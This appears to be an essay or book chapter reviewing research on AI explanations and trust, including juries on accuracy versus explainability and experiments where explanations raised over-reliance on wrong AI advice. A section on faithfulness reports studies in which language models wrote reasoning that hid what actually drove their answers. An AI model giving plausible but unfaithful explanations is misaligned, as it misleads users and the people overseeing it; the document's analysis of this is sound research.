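Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) surveys more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. He complains that AI researchers usually rely on their own intuitions of a good explanation, although experts on a model are badly placed to judge what will help a lay person. He draws four conclusions from the survey.

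People's questions are *contrastive*. Someone who asks why an event happened usually wants to know why it happened instead of some other event, which Miller calls the *foil*. He imagines a program that identifies small animals from a few features:

| Animal | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | No | 8 | No | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | No | 2 | Yes | 2 |
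| Bee | 6 | Yes | 5 | Yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | No | 5 | Yes | 2 |

The right explanation for a label depends on which alternative the user has in mind. If the program labels a picture "bee" and a user asks why it isn't a fly, the answer is that it has a stinger and a second pair of wings. The legs and eyes are irrelevant, because bees and flies have the same number of each. If she asks why the same picture isn't a spider, the legs and eyes matter too.

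Explanations are also *selected*. People rarely expect the complete cause of an event, and biases influence which causes they choose. For example, a bee differs from a spider in all five features, but a person would normally mention only one or two.

Miller's third point is that people find causes more satisfying than probabilities. "Most animals with these features are bees" is a poor answer unless it comes with an explanation of why the pattern holds. The most likely explanation also isn't always the best one for the listener.

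Finally, explanation is social. The explainer chooses what to mention based on what she thinks the other person already believes, and the other person can ask further questions. In Miller's imagined example, a program explains that it labelled a picture "spider" because of the eight legs. When the user objects that an octopus can have eight legs too, the program replies that it only classifies arthropods, the group that includes insects and spiders, whereas a fixed printout could not have responded to the objection.

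### What explanation methods supply

A common way to explain a model's decision is to list the features that contributed most to it. Suppose a lender's model gives an applicant 70 points for her income and 32 for her years at the same address, and takes off 10 for a missed payment. Her total is 92, and the pass mark is 100. An accurate list of the largest contributions puts income first and the missed payment last. But she wants to know why she was refused rather than accepted, and the missed payment is the reason, because she would have had 102 points without it.

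More complicated models make this harder. Ankolekar notes that feature rankings show which variables mattered, but not how they interacted or why a particular threshold was important. Heat maps show which areas of an image were important, but not what the model detected there. A confidence score may help someone decide whether to get a second opinion, but it gives a probability without a cause, so by Miller's account it doesn't answer the question "why?"

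Language models can supply what these methods lack. A chatbot can answer "why this and not that?", pick out two reasons, adapt them to the listener and answer follow-up questions. But the reasons it gives may not match how it reached the answer. Ankolekar warns that after-the-fact explanations can be plausible and still misdescribe a model's internal logic. Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, worry that people who find such explanations convincing will ask for fewer of them later. It used to be hard to produce an explanation in this form without some understanding of the subject. Language models can do so easily, so an explanation that meets all of Miller's conditions is weak evidence that the answer is right.

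### Accuracy or explanation

How much accuracy would people give up for an explanation? In February 2019, two citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry spent five days on this question. van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, describe how the organisers chose 36 jurors to resemble the population of England. Jurors heard from experts, including one who argued for accuracy and one who argued for explanation. They then chose between three imaginary systems for each of four uses:

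| Use | 75% accurate, full explanation | 85% accurate, partial explanation | 95% accurate, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 votes | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Choosing offenders for rehabilitation instead of prosecution | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the medical cases, jurors wanted a fast and correct decision and thought an explanation could come later or would be of little use. One group said of the kidney case, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won." In the other two cases, jurors wanted applicants and offenders to be able to challenge a decision, learn from it or check it for bias.

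In 1,000 decisions about offenders, the fully explained system would make 250 mistakes and the unexplained one 50. If explanations helped people find and correct mistakes, they would have to correct 200 of the 250, or 80 per cent, for the explained system to do as well as the unexplained one, which seems a lot to hope for. But one juror thought accuracy mattered less for offenders because the data were "so subjective anyway". This is a serious point, because if past decisions were biased, a system that reproduces 95 per cent of them is accurate only in the sense that it matches them.

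Some jurors also had mixed feelings that the votes don't show. Thirteen thought it at least fairly important for kidney patients to get an explanation, but only three voted for a system that gave one, so at least ten voted against something they valued. McGrath (2021), in *Accuracy and Explainability in Artificial Intelligence*, reinterprets the juries' findings as ambivalence and argues that other forms of explanation might have led to different findings.

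The juries' design may have widened the difference between jurors' views on medical and other uses. In the medical cases they heard from people close to the patients' perspective, including someone waiting for a kidney, and in the others from recruiters and criminal justice experts. The choice they were given between accuracy and explanation was also partly artificial. The ICO's *Project explAIn* (2019), a report by Britain's data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute on the same juries, acknowledges that some experts consider this a false dichotomy because there are ways to explain highly accurate systems. It adds that the materials arguably overemphasised accuracy and left out how robust the systems were.

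Surveys with many more people found a similar preference for accuracy. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. People wanted an explanation when they didn't have to give anything up for it. Representative samples from the two countries rated its importance at 3.7 on average across a range of uses, on a scale from 1 to 5. Ratings were higher when the stakes were high or the AI was allocating something scarce. They hardly changed when another study varied the AI's accuracy from 60 to 90 per cent.

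Nussberger and colleagues then had people choose a point on a slider that ran from an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable to one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. Among 1,344 Americans, the average position favored accuracy, and slightly more so when the stakes were high. So people seem to want explanations most in high-stakes situations, where they are also most willing to give them up for accuracy.

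However, "Prioritize accuracy" overstates a modest result. By the paper's figures, the average was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the middle of the slider, so many answers must have been on the other side. The effect of high stakes was very small in that sample (0.06 standard deviations). An AI that is "not at all accurate" is useless, so it is surprising that the average wasn't further toward accuracy.

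The two projects' findings on high stakes conflict. Being prosecuted is serious, yet jurors chose the full explanation most often for decisions about prosecution. Their reasons suggest that the stakes matter less than what a person can do with an explanation. An offender can use one to point out an error in his record, while a stroke patient can't use one to dispute a scan.

Professionals may differ from the public. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey by Diprose and colleagues in which 88 per cent of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI to unexplainable AI. The survey did not ask them to give up any accuracy for explanations, which may account for much of the difference. But physicians also have to answer for their decisions, whereas patients are already used to relying on someone else's judgement.

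### A stricter standard for machines

People often accept human decisions without much explanation. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) argues that critics of AI risk applying a double standard, because human reasoning is opaque too. A doctor can give reasons for a diagnosis, but nobody asks her to describe the brain activity behind it, and her stated reasons may not be the ones that led her to it.

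Part of the difference may come from people overestimating how well they understand human decisions. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, found that people thought they understood a doctor's decisions better than an algorithm's. When they had to explain how each reached a decision, their sense of understanding fell more for the doctor than for the algorithm. They had apparently assumed that a doctor thinks much as they do. Someone who assumes this may reject an AI as a black box and choose a doctor whose reasoning is equally opaque to them.

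Manners may also affect when people ask for explanations. Joseph Walther, a co-author of a 2026 experiment on transparency in online dating, told Penn State that asking a person to explain surprising behaviour can be intrusive and awkward, while people seem unafraid to ask a machine. People may therefore have wanted explanations from humans too but been reluctant to ask.

When asked directly, only one of the English jurors thought that an AI should explain its decisions where a human normally wouldn't, and most wanted AI explanations to resemble human ones. Some of the data scientists, executives and lawyers whom the ICO consulted saw an unwarranted "exceptionalism" in demands for more detail from AI than from people. Others replied that people tend to give explanations that make themselves look good, so human practice is a poor standard.

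There are better reasons for being stricter with machines. If a hundred firms buy the same biased software, it may reject the same people at all of them, whereas a biased recruiter affects only one firm's applicants. People also have a fair idea of what a competent person can do, but Dreyfuss and Raux found that this knowledge misleads them about AI. A doctor can lose her licence, but some jurors wondered who would be responsible if an AI's diagnosis killed someone.

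These arguments justify asking for more evidence about an AI, but that evidence need not be an explanation. Testing the recruitment software on thousands of applications would reveal a repeated bias more reliably than reading its reasons for rejecting one person. The case for requiring an explanation is strongest when the affected person needs it to contest the decision. In other cases, insisting on an explanation can leave people with a less accurate human decision-maker whose explanations are of a more familiar kind.

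### When the result is a surprise

Whether people want an explanation also depends on whether they like the result. Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, tested this in an online course where students graded each other's essays and an algorithm adjusted the grades for bias. The experiment had 103 students, according to the marketing research company WARC. One group saw only their grade, a second also got an explanation of how the algorithm had calculated it, and a third got that explanation and more details about their results.

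Students who received a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless they got the explanation. Adding the extra details removed this benefit. Among students whose grade matched their expectations, trust did not vary with how much information they saw. The three groups had only about 34 students each, and only some of those students were disappointed, so the finding that too much information is harmful needs more support.

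*Algorithmic Transparency and User Perceptions* (2018) reports a partly different pattern for software that predicted emotions from people's writing. Transparency again limited the damage when a prediction violated a user's expectations, but when a prediction matched them, seeing how the software worked made it seem less accurate. Perhaps these users had assumed the software was more sophisticated than it was.

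In both experiments, people compared the system with their own expectations, which may be wrong. A student who expected 80 and got 65 has good reason to trust the algorithm less if she deserved 80, but not if she deserved 65. Kizilcec measured trust but not whether it was deserved, so an explanation that restored trust may have corrected one student's error and led another to drop a justified complaint. A student who deserved 65 but got the 80 she expected is the least likely to look for a fault.

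### Where explanation runs out

Some explanations may not be worth completing even when everyone is honest and willing. Truong and colleagues reach this conclusion with a model of explanation as a search. The explainer's knowledge is a network of N concepts, one of which she wants to explain. The listener already knows K of the others. The explainer tries one concept after another until she finds one that the listener shares, and from there she can build a path to the new idea. If every concept connects to every other, the search takes on average

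N ÷ (K + 1) attempts

An explainer who knows 300 concepts and shares 10 of them with the listener needs about 27 attempts on average to find a shared one. With only one shared concept, the average is about 150. If the number of shared concepts stays the same, the search gets longer as the explainer knows more, so a system's valuable expertise also makes it harder to explain.

Each attempt takes time, and neither side knows how many concepts they share. Suppose they consider every number from 0 to 299 equally likely. The chance that the first attempt succeeds is then 1 in 2. It falls to 1 in 3 after one failure, 1 in 4 after two, and 1 in 11 after nine. If the explanation is worth the time of ten attempts, they are right to stop at that point, even though the chance that they share no concepts is still only 1 in 30.

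Truong and colleagues conclude that people will sometimes have to choose between rejecting a good answer and accepting it on trust. They consider trust inferior to understanding, because someone who accepts an answer without understanding it can't easily adapt it to a new case. They propose basing that trust on a record of reliability in a particular field, like the one that leads people to trust calculators.

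"Inevitable" is too strong for what the model establishes. The explainer in the model tries concepts without knowing what the listener understands, but a good teacher first asks what the student knows, which could shorten the search to a few steps. Miller's account of explanation as a conversation describes this process. In the model, an explanation also either succeeds completely or fails, though a truster may need only the part that answers her question.

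To predict crop yields, Zhu and colleagues used *federated learning*, which trains a model on each farm's own data and combines only the resulting models. The team found the method and its privacy guarantees difficult to explain, but the farmers were satisfied with a partial explanation: their data never left the local server, and the system used strong encryption. This told them what they wanted to know about privacy, but they couldn't check it, so they relied on their trust in the team.

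## What explanations do to trust

The farmers in Zhu and colleagues' project were content with an explanation that they had no way of checking. Such an explanation can raise trust, which is an improvement if people trusted the system too little. But people who already accept a system's mistakes instead need help to trust its right answers more than its wrong ones, which is much harder to achieve.

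### Explanations without information

People often trust a system more when it gives explanations. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) compared explanations given as rules, ordinary language and pictures. Total scores on a trust questionnaire rose with all three. Some of this effect may come from getting an explanation, whatever it contains.

Researchers can test this idea with explanations that have no content. In 1978, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz found that people at a photocopier would let someone go first almost as readily for an empty reason ("because I have to make copies") as for a real one, as long as the favour was small. They called such reasons *placebic*. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) cites a 2019 study by Eiband and colleagues in which thirty people used a meal-recommendation program with a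 real explanation, a placebic one or none. The placebic explanations produced about as much trust as the real ones. With only about ten people per group, the study could easily have missed a difference between the two kinds, but the result resembles Ehsan and Riedl's finding on unlabelled numbers.

Explanations don't always raise trust. In the survey by Marmolejo-Ramos and colleagues, a sentence of technical wording had no overall effect on trust. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) compared three classifiers, one nearly always right, one right about three quarters of the time and one nearly always wrong. Adding an explanation lowered trust in the best classifier and made no difference to trust in the worst. People followed the middle classifier's predictions most when the explanations reflected how it worked, and rejected its predictions most when the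 explanations were random. So people can notice a nonsensical explanation, at least when the system also makes visible mistakes.

Findings on clinicians are also mixed. Rosenbacke (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, screened 778 articles and found ten that measured how explanations affected practising clinicians' trust. Explanations raised trust in five studies, had no effect in three, and could raise or lower it in two, depending on how clear and coherent they were. These counts are a poor guide to the size of the effect because one study had 295 physicians and another had two. All ten studies had at least a moderate risk of bias.

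Two studies in the review also measured the quality of decisions. Gaube and colleagues gave 223 physicians advice on X-rays, with or without marks on the image to explain it. The marks improved accuracy among non-radiologists but not radiologists, and neither group became more confident. In a study by Naiseh and colleagues, 41 clinicians prescribing chemotherapy accepted recommendations more readily when an explanation came with them, but the explanations did not help them identify incorrect recommendations. The review covers research up to March 2023, so it provides little evidence about the fluent explanations that language models now write.

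### An experiment with medical students

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, tested such explanations on 257 fourth- to sixth-year students at a Chinese medical school. Each student worked through 15 cases, for a total of 3,855 decisions. Each case described a patient and listed five drugs, only one of which was right. The student divided 100 points among the drugs according to how likely each was to be right, saw advice from the language model GPT-4o, then divided the points again. The payment rules rewarded honest answers.

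Half the students saw only the AI's advice, and the other half also read its reasons. In one explanation, the AI listed a patient's cholesterol readings, compared them with the recommended levels and argued for a particular statin. The AI was right in 73.4 per cent of cases in the full test bank. In a preliminary test without AI, the students were right 61.7 per cent of the time.

Khanna and colleagues measured accuracy by the number of points on the right drug after the advice:

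| | Without explanation | With explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 87.4 | 93.7 | +6.3 |
| AI wrong | 14.3 | 9.4 | −4.9 |
| All cases | 67.9 | 71.2 | +3.3 |

The explanations helped overall because the AI was right much more often than it was wrong (0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 = 3.3). An undated draft of the same paper, *AI Transparency Paradox* by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, instead reports a gain of 4.3 points when the AI was right, a loss of 4.6 when it was wrong and a net gain of 3.2. But that gain and loss would produce a net gain of only about 1.9, whereas the figures in the December 2025 version are consistent with each other.

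The explanations could have produced this net gain in accuracy just by bringing students closer to copying the AI, even if the students didn't use them to judge its advice. A student who put all 100 points on the AI's drug every time would have averaged about 73, more than either group managed.

The effects were largest when the student and the AI disagreed about the right drug:

| Student's first choice | AI's advice | Without explanation | With explanation |
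|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 96.2 | 96.8 |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7 | 21.3 |
| Wrong | Right | 74.6 | 88.4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9 | 3.6 |

Explanations helped many students who had started with the wrong drug to correct their choice, but led many others to give up the right one. Both effects were about 14 points. Explanations also made the students more confident when the AI was wrong. Their points were more concentrated, scoring 0.89 with explanations and 0.84 without, on a scale from 0.2 (20 points on every drug) to 1 (all points on one drug).

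### The persuasiveness weight

Khanna and colleagues explain these results with a modified version of Bayes' rule. Suppose a student thinks there is a probability p that a certain drug is right, and then the AI recommends it. The AI's accuracy is μ, and when it is wrong it is equally likely to pick any of the four wrong drugs. The student's new belief in the drug is

(p × μ × W) ÷ [(p × μ × W) + (1 − p) × (1 − μ) ÷ 4]

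where W = exp(λq)

W, the *persuasiveness weight*, depends on q, the quality of the explanation as the student perceives it (from 0 to 1), and on λ, the student's susceptibility to explanations. W grows as q or λ increases. If λ is 0, W is 1 and the formula is ordinary Bayes' rule.

For example, suppose p is 0.30 and μ is 0.73. Without an explanation, the student's belief should rise to 0.219 ÷ (0.219 + 0.047) = 0.82. If a good explanation doubles the weight (W = 2), the belief rises to 0.438 ÷ (0.438 + 0.047) = 0.90. The student then behaves as if the AI were 84 per cent accurate rather than 73 per cent.

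The extra weight would do no harm if explanations for right answers were better than those for wrong ones. The model assumes that they are equally good on average, because a language model bases its explanation on the same reading of the case as its answer, and it can write fluently in support of a right or a wrong answer. Khanna and colleagues contrast this with research by Graeber, Roth and Schesch on explanations between people. Those explanations helped the truth spread, largely because people gave richer explanations for right answers, and these were especially persuasive. Someone used to human explanations might therefore reasonably take a rich explanation from an AI as a sign that its answer is right, and be misled.

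The formula also works in reverse. From how far a student's belief moved, Khanna and colleagues calculated how accurate a perfect Bayesian would have to think the AI was in order to move that far:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 83.9% | 88.2% |
| AI wrong | 75.8% | 79.2% |

Students who saw explanations treated an AI that was about 73 per cent accurate as if it were 88 per cent accurate when it was right and 79 per cent accurate when it was wrong. Khanna and colleagues call the excess "over-reliance". But most of it also occurred without explanations, which added only 4.3 percentage points when the AI was right and 3.4 when it was wrong.

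Also, 73 per cent is not the right standard for every case. A student who knows some pharmacology can see that a drug suits the patient, and should then trust that advice more than the AI's average record warrants. Better evidence of a problem is that explanations barely changed the difference between right and wrong advice, which was 8.1 points without them and 9.0 with them. The explanations made all the advice more convincing but did very little to help students see which of it was wrong.

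Khanna and colleagues also tested whether percentages would make students more cautious. Some students saw a single recommended drug, and others saw the AI's top two with percentages, such as "70% medication B, 30% medication A". When the AI was wrong, students who saw percentages lost 6.6 points if they were also given explanations, and the others lost 3.1. The researchers conclude that explanations turn an honest statement of doubt into false certainty. But the difference between the two losses could easily be chance, since their standard errors are 2.4 and 2.1. Even with explanations, students who saw percentages put more points on the right drug when the AI was wrong (11.6) than students who saw a single recommendation (7.3).

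The paper's policy advice is also doubtful. It estimates that explaining the AI's advice only to less competent physicians would raise accuracy by 4.7 points, compared with 3.3 for explaining it to everyone. But 4.7 appears to be the average gain within the less competent half. If the other half got no explanations and gained nothing, the average gain for everyone would be about 2.3 points, less than the 3.3 from explaining the advice to everyone. The estimates do support withholding explanations from one smaller group, competent students who were unsure of their answers. They gained 3.6 points from explanations when the AI was right and lost 12.4 when it was wrong, for a net loss of 0.7. That loss is small, and identifying such people in a hospital would require testing everyone's competence first.

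### When checking is worth the effort

Earlier research found the same pattern with simpler tasks. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) describes 2021 work by Bansal and colleagues in which people judged the sentiment of texts and answered reading comprehension questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, even when humans had written the explanations. People performed no better with explanations than with the AI's answers alone.

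Vasconcelos and colleagues think that people in such experiments made a sensible choice about effort. Understanding an explanation of a reading comprehension answer takes about as much work as reading the passage. Someone who doesn't want to do that work has no reason to read the explanation closely, so she accepts the answer. On this account, explanations should reduce over-reliance when checking them takes much less work than solving the problem.

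Suppose a wrong answer costs someone £10, and the AI is wrong 20 per cent of the time. She can solve any problem correctly herself, but she would pay £3 to avoid the effort. If she checks the AI's explanation and finds an error, she then has to solve the problem.

| What she does | Average cost per problem |
|---|---|
| Accepts every answer | 0.2 × £10 = £2.00 |
| Solves every problem herself | £3.00 |
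| Checks explanations that take £1 of effort and expose every error | £1 + 0.2 × £3 = £1.60 |
| Checks explanations that take £2 of effort and expose every error | £2 + 0.2 × £3 = £2.60 |
| Checks explanations that take £1 of effort and expose half the errors | £1 + 0.1 × £3 + 0.1 × £10 = £2.30 |

Checking beats blind acceptance only if the explanation is easy to check and likely to expose an error. The stakes matter too. If a wrong answer cost her £20, accepting every answer would cost £4 per problem, more than any of the other strategies.

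Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five studies with 731 people in total. Participants chose which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. Some saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw its path highlighted on the maze. When the answer was wrong, the path went through a wall.

In the first study, which had 340 participants, highlighted paths reduced over-reliance for large mazes (50 by 50 squares), where tracing a highlighted path is far easier than finding one, but not for small (10 by 10) or medium (25 by 25) mazes. In later studies, over-reliance fell further when the explanation was easier to check, such as a highlighted path rather than a list of directions like "left, up, right". It also fell when people could earn more for a right answer.

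The mazes were unusually favourable to explanations because every wrong answer came with a visible flaw. A medical student who reads an argument for the wrong drug sees no such flaw, and may need to know the right answer already to find the mistake. The studies therefore show that people will check an explanation if checking takes little effort and is reliable. Whether a language model's explanations meet those conditions depends on the task and the reader.

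### Different tasks and different readers

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, got opposite results for two kinds of task. In their first study, 27 people worked on visual puzzles, picking the missing panel in a grid of shapes. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation, either a written argument or a heat map. After the explanation they were more confident but no more accurate. Accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent after the AI's answer and was 48.8 per cent after the explanation. Confidence stayed about the same after the AI's answer (3.66 before and 3.61 after, on a five-point scale) and rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

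A second study with 100 people also found no significant benefit from explanations on these puzzles. But a third, in which 80 people answered logic questions from the US law school admission test, found a large one. The AI was right on 60 per cent of the questions, and each group had 20 people:

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
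| The AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and the AI's probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People given the language model's explanations accepted more of the right answers and corrected more of the wrong ones, so they were not just trusting the AI more. They were the only group that did better than the AI alone.

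The effort of checking may explain why the results differed between the tasks. People answering a logic question can compare each step of a written explanation with the question's text. Checking a written explanation of a grid of shapes requires translating the words back into the picture, which may be as hard as solving the puzzle. But Cohen and colleagues did not measure this effort, and different models wrote the explanations for the two tasks, which could also have caused the difference. Even in the best group, people left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

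Readers who know the subject should also find checking easier. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each to diagnose. The radiologists averaged 13.6 years of experience and could examine the scans themselves. One group had no AI. The others had advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

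Radiologists who saw an AI's step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw a plain diagnosis. Part of the 7.2-point difference probably comes from better advice, because asking a language model to reason in steps can change its answer. GPT-4 was right in 80 per cent of cases with reasoning and 75 per cent without. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the AI's correctness was the same in every format, radiologists were right 94.0 per cent of the time with reasoning and 89.6 per cent with a plain diagnosis, but the difference was not significant. They point out that this comparison leaves out the cases where the AI's help mattered most. Radiologists still did better with reasoning in a separate analysis of all the cases, which adjusted for whether the advice was correct.

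Spitzer and colleagues suggest that reasoning helped radiologists spot the AI's errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the list of five diagnoses. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis 30 per cent of the time when they saw reasoning and 25 to 31 per cent of the time when they saw a plain diagnosis. With the list, they followed the wrong top answer 63 to 80 per cent of the time, perhaps because five named options looked like a complete set. Compared with a plain diagnosis, reasoning did not make radiologists better at rejecting errors, but it did not make them clearly worse at it either, as it did the medical students.

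Readers who know the field can check an explanation more easily, but they also have less to gain from it. That may be why the marks on X-rays in Gaube and colleagues' study helped physicians without radiology training but not radiologists. Explanations are most likely to help readers who couldn't easily have found the answer alone but can recognise a bad argument for it.

### Showing the evidence

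A system can also make its answers easier to check by giving people the evidence it used. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to assess an AI's verdicts on eight claims, including one that a windmill can never produce as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, participants had five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group read an explanation of the verdict, another an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a third saw only the verdict and the AI's certainty as a percentage. Everyone could open the two documents behind the verdict with a click.

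The type of explanation had no significant effect on how often people used the AI's verdict, how confident they were or how much they trusted the AI. With about 70 people in each group, the study could have missed a small effect. All three groups used the AI's verdict about twice as often when it was right as when it was wrong (73 and 36 per cent of the time on average).

The explanations probably mattered so little because almost everyone opened at least some of the documents. In earlier studies, only 10 to 28 per cent of people followed links to outside sources. People without an explanation opened all the documents 83 per cent of the time, compared with 55 and 57 per cent in the two groups that had one, so explanations replaced some of the reading. This saves time if the explanation represents the documents fairly, but people who read only the explanation can't tell whether it does.

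Participants still had to judge the documents themselves. Warren and colleagues had removed the names of the sources, and some participants took statistics as a sign of reliability. They could have trusted a false claim for the same reason if it included figures.

### Showing the limitations

A developer could show people where a system fails instead of explaining its answers. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tried this with 418 members of the British public in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*. Participants saw an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions, each with a melanoma score, a reliability score, and a map of the areas that had influenced the assessment.

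Beforehand, one group saw no examples of the AI's assessments. Other groups saw confident examples, uncertain ones or one of each. A final group saw one of each and also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the AI's assessment, even though the lesion was the same. This information had some effect on people's trust in individual assessments, compared with the group that saw no examples, though the researchers call the differences inconsistent. It had no significant effect on their general trust in the AI, as measured by a questionnaire, after adjusting for differences between participants, such as their propensity to trust.

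People's trust also did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases. They had little chance to learn, because they never found out whether each lesion was a melanoma.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that experience with the system mattered more than the introduction. Each person saw one of five sets of cases, and the AI was more accurate on some sets than on others. The set accounted for about 31 per cent of the variation in the gap between people's trust and the AI's performance, and the introduction for about 3 per cent. But the set could have much of this effect even if nobody noticed how accurate the AI was. If everyone rated their trust in the AI at 70 out of 100, people whose set had an accuracy of 70 per cent would look perfectly calibrated, and people whose set had an accuracy of 50 per cent would be 20 points off. The set accounted for only about 6 per cent of the variation in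 the trust ratings themselves.

### Whether written reasoning is a true record

A language model's step-by-step reasoning may not show how it reached its answer, even though it looks as if it does. Sun's thesis separates three qualities of explanations. An explanation is *plausible* if people find it coherent and understandable, *useful* if it helps them reach their goal, and *faithful* if it reflects the process that produced the answer.

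Researchers can test faithfulness by changing what the model reads. If an explanation names a word as decisive, deleting that word should change the answer or at least make it less likely. Researchers can also add an influence and check whether the explanation mentions it. Turpin and colleagues did this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) by giving models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. This made the models more likely to answer A on a new question, even when A was wrong. The models' written reasoning didn't mention the pattern, and often argued for the wrong answer on its merits.

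That experiment shows that a model can produce a sensible argument that leaves out what actually influenced the model. Newer models have long surpassed the ones tested, so the results don't establish how often reasoning is unfaithful today. Faithfulness is also hard to measure, and part of Sun's thesis tests whether the existing measures are reliable.

How much this matters depends on what the reader wants to know. If she only wants to know whether one answer is right, and can verify every step of the argument, it makes no difference how the model found the answer. A proof can be valid even if its author guessed the result first. Readers can often check the answer to a logic question this way.

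People need faithful explanations to predict what a system will do next. Suppose a lender's model rejects an applicant because of her postcode, but the explanation blames a missed payment. She may really have missed one, and that would be a good reason to reject her. But if she makes every payment for a year and applies again from the same address, the model will reject her again. A regulator who reads a thousand such explanations will find no sign of discrimination by neighbourhood. Neither the applicant nor the regulator has learned how the model makes its decisions, so any trust they place in it because of the explanations is unwarranted in Jacovi, Miller and colleagues' sense.

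Even with a single answer, a reader who can't verify the steps has to take the reasoning as a sign of the model's competence. Experts may not examine the reasoning very closely either. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, the radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study agreed with it 91 per cent of the time if the reasoning was correct and 94 per cent of the time if it contained errors. They may have been confident of the diagnosis from the scan and not needed the reasoning, but a developer can't tell from their agreement whether the reasoning was sound.

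### Making people think first

If people skip or skim explanations, designers can try to make them think by using *cognitive forcing*, which means features that interrupt quick acceptance, such as making people wait for the AI's advice, ask for it or commit to their own answer first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several of these features in 2021 with 199 people, who judged the nutritional content of meals from photographs. People accepted fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions with cognitive forcing than with ordinary explanations.

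This had drawbacks. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that people also accepted fewer of the AI's correct suggestions, so part of the effect was a general reluctance to follow the AI. People did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a company that chooses its design by customer satisfaction would tend to reject the most effective one. People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more than people who don't, although the second group is presumably more likely to accept answers without checking.

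Another drawback of asking people for a first answer is that they become attached to it, as they did in Berger and colleagues' datasets. Making people commit to an answer makes sense where they tend to accept too much AI advice, but it could do harm where they already reject too much of it.

Another proposal, *evaluative AI*, has the system give the evidence for and against each option without recommending one. This removes the single answer that people might accept without thinking, but gives them more to read. Of two related designs, Villavicencio and colleagues' diagram of arguments for and against an answer did not make people more accurate, and Spitzer and colleagues' list of diagnoses led radiologists to follow more wrong advice. Neither is a fair test of the proposal, because both designs still showed people the AI's top answer.

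A designer can also save people's attention for the cases that need it. Cohen and colleagues used people's answers from their second study to calculate how accurate the results would have been if the software had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top probability was well ahead of the next one, and otherwise kept the person's answer. Accuracy on the visual puzzles would have been 69.5 per cent, compared with 60.5 per cent when people saw the same probabilities and decided for themselves. Nobody has yet used such a system in these experiments. The approach also depends on the AI's probabilities being informative, and in Khanna and colleagues' experiment they hardly were. GPT-4o was right in 74.4 per cent of the cases where it was most confident, only one percentage point above its average accuracy.

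## Trust based on certificates, institutions and other people

Checking an AI system takes access to it, time and some knowledge of the subject, and most people who depend on AI lack at least one of these. A patient may never see the program that analyzed her scan, and the manager who bought it for the hospital may have read only the brochure, so both have to rely on someone else's judgment of the program.

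### How judgements spread

The trustworthiness assessment model describes how one person estimates a system's trustworthiness from cues. At the model's second level, Schlicker and colleagues propose that each person's assessment produces new cues for other people. A *primary cue* comes directly from the system, such as the error rate that a developer measures in a test. A *secondary cue* comes from someone else's assessment, such as a certificate, a manual, a chief executive's speech or a colleague's recommendation.

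Suppose a developer tests a diagnostic program and writes a summary of the results. A certifier reads the summary, perhaps runs some tests, and issues a label. A hospital manager sees the label and buys the program, and a doctor starts using it because her colleagues seem happy with it. Judgements can also pass from users back to the developer. If the doctor reports a fault, the developer may think less of the program and repair it, and the earlier judgements are then about the old version.

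Secondary cues save people from repeating each other's work, but they can be wrong. Some are fraudulent, like Volkswagen's data on car emissions, and others come from people who misjudged the system. A cue can also be true but incomplete, because the developer wanted to keep things simple or had to protect trade secrets. For example, the developer of the screening system described earlier might tell a certifier that the system is 90 per cent accurate without mentioning that most of its alarms are false when the disease is rare.

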